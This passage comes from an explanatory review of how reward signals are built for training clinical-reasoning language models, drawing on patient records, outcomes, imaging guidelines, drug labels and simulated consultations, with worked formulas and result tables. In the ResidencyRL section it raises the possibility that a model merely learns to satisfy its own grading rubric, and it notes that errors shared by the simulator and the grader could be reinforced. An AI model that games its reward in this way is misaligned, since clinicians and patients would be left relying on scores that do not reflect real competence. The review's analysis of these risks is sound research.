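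The study also shows a weakness in the AI Clinician's evaluation, which relied on *importance sampling*. This method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. In the stroke data, a few patients received such large weights that the 44,894 records provided only as much information as about 94 equally weighted records. Rhee notes that the AI Clinician's developers did not report checking their results with fitted Q-evaluation or testing whether the reward reflected how sick patients already were.

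### Deciding which outcomes count

Even without confounding, someone has to choose which outcome to reward. Clot-preventing drugs mainly prevent another stroke, so disability at three months is an indirect measure of their benefit. When Rhee looked at further ischaemic strokes directly, no treatment comparison showed a significant reduction.

Rewards with several parts also need weights. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained policies to set ventilators for patients with covid-19, using data from 1,118 intensive-care admissions in the Netherlands. Their reward combined measures of gas exchange with death and length of stay, under six weightings. Of the 17,182 policies that performed well at first, 44% did poorly when the researchers changed the weights. A reasoning model trained on one weighting could likewise learn a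 plan that looks good only to people who share its designers' priorities.

Laboratory results are available sooner than survival outcomes and can be easier to link to a particular treatment. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict a patient's potassium or sodium level after a dose the patient did not receive. They converted each prediction into a reward to help evaluate new dosing policies. The predictions improved the estimates most when the new policy differed greatly from doctors' past decisions, though adding more predictions eventually stopped helping.

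This could let GRPO score all four plans for a patient. However, the researchers could check the predicted levels only for doses that patients had received. They also chose treatments with well-established guidelines and fairly predictable effects. It is much harder to predict how the woman with the inflamed gallbladder would have fared after a different scan.

Their reward formula shows how easily a sensible-looking design can misjudge danger. A level inside the normal range earns 1. Above the upper limit b, a level x earns

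R(x) = exp(−½ × ((x − b) ÷ 2.5)²)

A potassium level of 7.0 can stop the heart, but with an upper limit of 5.0 it would still score 0.73. That may be acceptable for testing an evaluation method, but training a model on this reward would penalize overdoses too little.

### Guidelines as an answer key

Guidelines avoid some of these difficulties because experts have already weighed the evidence and written down their reasons. The American College of Radiology publishes criteria for 257 imaging topics, rating each scan as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* used 30 of these topics, which gave about 1,800 combinations of condition, patient type and scan. A language model, with human oversight, condensed the experts' explanations into short factual claims.

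The reward compares each expert claim with the most similar sentence in the model's reasoning, then averages the similarities:

R = correct × average similarity

"Correct" is 1 if the model gives the right rating and 0 otherwise. If the best matches for three expert claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.7 and a wrong one earns 0, however good its reasoning. Like CARE's filter, this stops a correct guess from earning full reward, but it does so by comparing the model's reasoning with what experts wrote.

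The table shows macro F1, which averages performance equally across the three ratings. The first three models have 8 billion parameters and were trained with reinforcement learning. The last column covers four conditions kept out of training.

| Model | Familiar conditions | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the correct rating | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Same reward, with published evidence in the prompt | 45.6% | 40.5% |
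| Evidence in the prompt, with the reasoning reward | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, no extra training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

Putting published evidence in the prompt added 12 points on familiar conditions, and the reasoning reward added another six. On unseen conditions the reward added four, and the much larger model did better without any training on the criteria. These results support rewarding good reasons, but they don't show that a small model trained this way has learned principles it can apply widely.

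A similarity score, like textual overlap, may miss a small change in wording that reverses the meaning. The developers acknowledge that their methods can miss logical errors and clinical nuances.

### Drug labels and the search for evidence

Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026) used official drug information instead in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*. Their model, ATHENA-R1, can use 212 tools to look up information such as approved uses, interactions and warnings. It is rewarded for answering correctly, formatting its output validly, gathering evidence, reasoning in several steps, basing tool requests on available information, and avoiding repetition, but not for agreeing with clinicians' orders.

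The training tasks came from American drug labels. On 456 cases in which the right drug depended on details such as pregnancy or other medicines, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.2%. Training it to imitate generated examples raised this to 66.5%, and reinforcement learning with the six-part reward raised it to 74.8%. Most of the improvement came from imitation, though the further eight points are still a useful gain.

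Rewarding a model for gathering evidence may teach it to use tools when access alone does not. When Gao and colleagues let GPT-5 use the same tools as ATHENA-R1, GPT-5 used them in only 1% of cases, while ATHENA-R1 used them in every case. But checking a source is useful only if the source contains the answer. A label can list an interaction that rules out a drug, yet it often gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining drugs.

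Doctors' reviews of ATHENA-R1 reflect this limit. Three doctors rated its advice on three real hospital cases and disagreed most about a heart-attack patient with severe asthma, giving average ratings of 4.75, 4.38 and 2.17 out of 5. Gao and colleagues report that disagreement was concentrated in cases with no single guideline-endorsed treatment.

### Where guidelines are silent

The argument for learning from behaviour is strongest in such cases. If Knecht and colleagues are right about how much care guidelines leave uncovered, a guideline reward will be most reliable for decisions that a model could already look up, and will help little with the rest.

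The imaging project was designed to go beyond existing guidelines by searching for studies and reasoning from them. Its four unseen conditions do not fully test this ability, because the radiologists' criteria had to cover them all to provide ratings to compare with the model's answers. The developers also removed cases on which the expert panel had not reached consensus, and those are probably closer to the decisions doctors find difficult.

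When guidelines don't address a behaviour, however, a developer has no written standard for telling an expert's insight from a local habit, and so can't assume the behaviour is reliable.

Guidelines can also be wrong or out of date. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach to sepsis, which set one blood-pressure target and a minimum volume of fluid. According to the paper, a single target increasingly looks inappropriate, and the balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated. A model trained to follow the old target would keep following it until someone changed the reward. A guideline reward is at least easy to rewrite, but a reward learned from old records can contain the same target even if nobody put it there.

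### Learning from simulated patients

In a simulation, a model can try an action and see what follows without putting anyone at risk. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulation on more than 57,000 invented cases. The model acts as the doctor in a text consultation of up to 60 messages, then submits a diagnosis, an urgency rating, a treatment plan and notes.

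In one simulated case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause such swelling, but she names it only if the doctor asks. The trained model asked and reached the right diagnosis. A hospital record might omit such a fact, but in the simulation the model can ask about it.

A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the whole consultation. It scores six areas between 0 and 1, which combine as follows:

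score = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 each for history, communication, notes and style)

Errors such as inventing facts or recommending a dangerous drug then incur penalties of up to 3 points. GRPO compares the totals for several consultations with the same patient. Each consultation receives a single total, so this is an outcome reward rather than a process reward.

Liévin and colleagues tested the model on 200 new adversarial cases, in which patients might play down symptoms, hide facts or resist advice.

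| Result on adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended a harmful action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The confidence intervals for diagnosis overlap (75.5–86.0% before training and 83.5–92.0% after), and on ordinary cases the score rose by only two points. The improvement in questioning is clearer, but the trained model still missed a warning sign in nearly a third of the adversarial cases, which would be alarming in a real clinic.

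Like CLR-voyance's main test, this test used the same case generator and rubric as the training. Liévin and colleagues accept that it mainly shows that the model learned to satisfy its reward, and they treat outside tests as their main evidence. On a separate set of 120 cases, each with three visits, the score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, while a combined score for diagnosis and management barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.7%. In another comparison, both models worked within a system that experts had tuned, and clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. These results make it unlikely that the model had only learned the quirks of one rubric.

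### Where the simulator gets its knowledge

The clinical knowledge in ResidencyRL comes mostly from other language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases, using the DDXPlus dataset to link diseases with plausible findings. The quality check also relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgement. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model being trained, also played the patients.

If Gemini has wrongly learned that a disease always causes fever, it may write every case of the disease with a fever and give full marks to a doctor who rules it out because the patient has none. Training would reinforce the mistake, and a test built the same way would not reveal it. DDXPlus should catch some errors, but it can't supply the unrecorded knowledge of expert clinicians that Knecht and colleagues want to capture. Simulation seems better suited to teaching a model to use knowledge it already has, for example by asking one more question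 before settling on a diagnosis.

The simulator also does not simulate the effects of treatment. If the model prescribes a drug, the patient neither recovers nor gets worse, and the grader judges the plan against the written case. The reward therefore depends on whether Gemini rates the treatment as correct, so it is much closer to a guideline reward than to an outcome reward.

The mix of cases is another possible source of bias. Liévin and colleagues drew cases equally from 81 conditions so that the model would train on enough cases of the uncommon ones. In real clinics, colds are far more common than rare emergencies. A model trained on the equal mix could overestimate the probability of rare diseases and order too many tests, unless it adjusts for how common each condition is among its patients.

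Hospital records could make a simulator more realistic. Liévin and colleagues list DiagAgent, which learns to order tests in a simulator built from MIMIC-IV. But such a simulator has to generate results for tests that doctors never ordered. If doctors skipped a test because a patient looked well, and the record doesn't show that the patient looked well, the generated results will probably resemble those of sicker patients.

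### Comparing the sources

| Source of reward | What it measures | Main bias | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical behaviour | How often clinicians choose an action | Hidden information, habits and shared errors | Many records with timed orders |
| Selected clinicians' behaviour | How often clinicians with better results choose it | The same, plus luck in selection and harmless or harmful quirks | Timed orders, outcomes and near-random assignment of patients |
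| Outcomes | How patients fared, or would probably have fared | Differences in severity, and a poor choice of outcome | Follow-up and comparable patients who received different treatments |
| Guidelines and drug labels | Agreement with published advice | Gaps, outdated advice and rules that don't suit the patient | Recommendations in a form that software can check |
| Simulation | Performance on invented cases | Errors shared by the simulator and the grader | Cases, a simulated patient and a grading rubric |

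Clinicians' behaviour is the easiest of these reward sources to collect for everyday decisions, because hospitals already record it. Outcomes are the closest to what patients care about, but they need the most careful analysis.

### Using behaviour as a starting point

A developer does not have to choose only one source. Expert behaviour could serve as the reference model, with the reward coming from elsewhere. The earlier formula then becomes

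π(a | s) ∝ π_E(a | s) · e^(r(s, a)/β)

where π_E is the experts' policy and r comes from outcomes or guidelines. If no guideline covers the man with the painful side, every action has the same r and the model keeps the experts' 60/30/10 split. Using agreement as the reward would have pushed the model towards CT. Now suppose a guideline gives ultrasound an extra 0.5 points. With β = 0.5, the split becomes 40% CT, 54% ultrasound and 7% no imaging.

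How well this works depends on the quality of r. Doctors chose treatment for 42% of the 1,000 patients with identical records, and 152 patients would die if a model copied that rate. The table shows the number of deaths when r is each option's estimated survival rate.

| Source of the survival estimates | Deaths with β = 0.02 | Deaths with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 129 | 146 |
| Raw survival rates in the records | 172 | 167 |

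A larger β keeps the model closer to what doctors usually do, which limits the harm from a bad estimate but also much of the benefit from a good one. Developers would therefore want a smaller β where the evidence comes from a trial than where it comes from ordinary records.

Some systems already mix sources. Roggeveen and colleagues used an outcome reward to train their ventilator policy but let it move each setting by at most one step from its current level, so past decisions limited what it could recommend. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined factors linked to death with indicators from sepsis guidelines in a reward based on inverse reinforcement learning.

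Outcomes can also be used to check a model after training. Gao and colleagues asked ATHENA-R1 to predict side effects in particular groups of patients, then looked for them in the records of 5.4 million people. Three of the six predictions had statistically significant support. The researchers caution that differences in how ill the patients were could still explain some of these associations.

Combining reward sources is most useful when they make different mistakes. A guideline check could catch the drop in bypass operations when patients turn 80, because the guidelines recommend no such change. It would not help with the 1,000 patients whose severity is missing from the record. For those patients, the model would still need to ask the clinician at the bedside.
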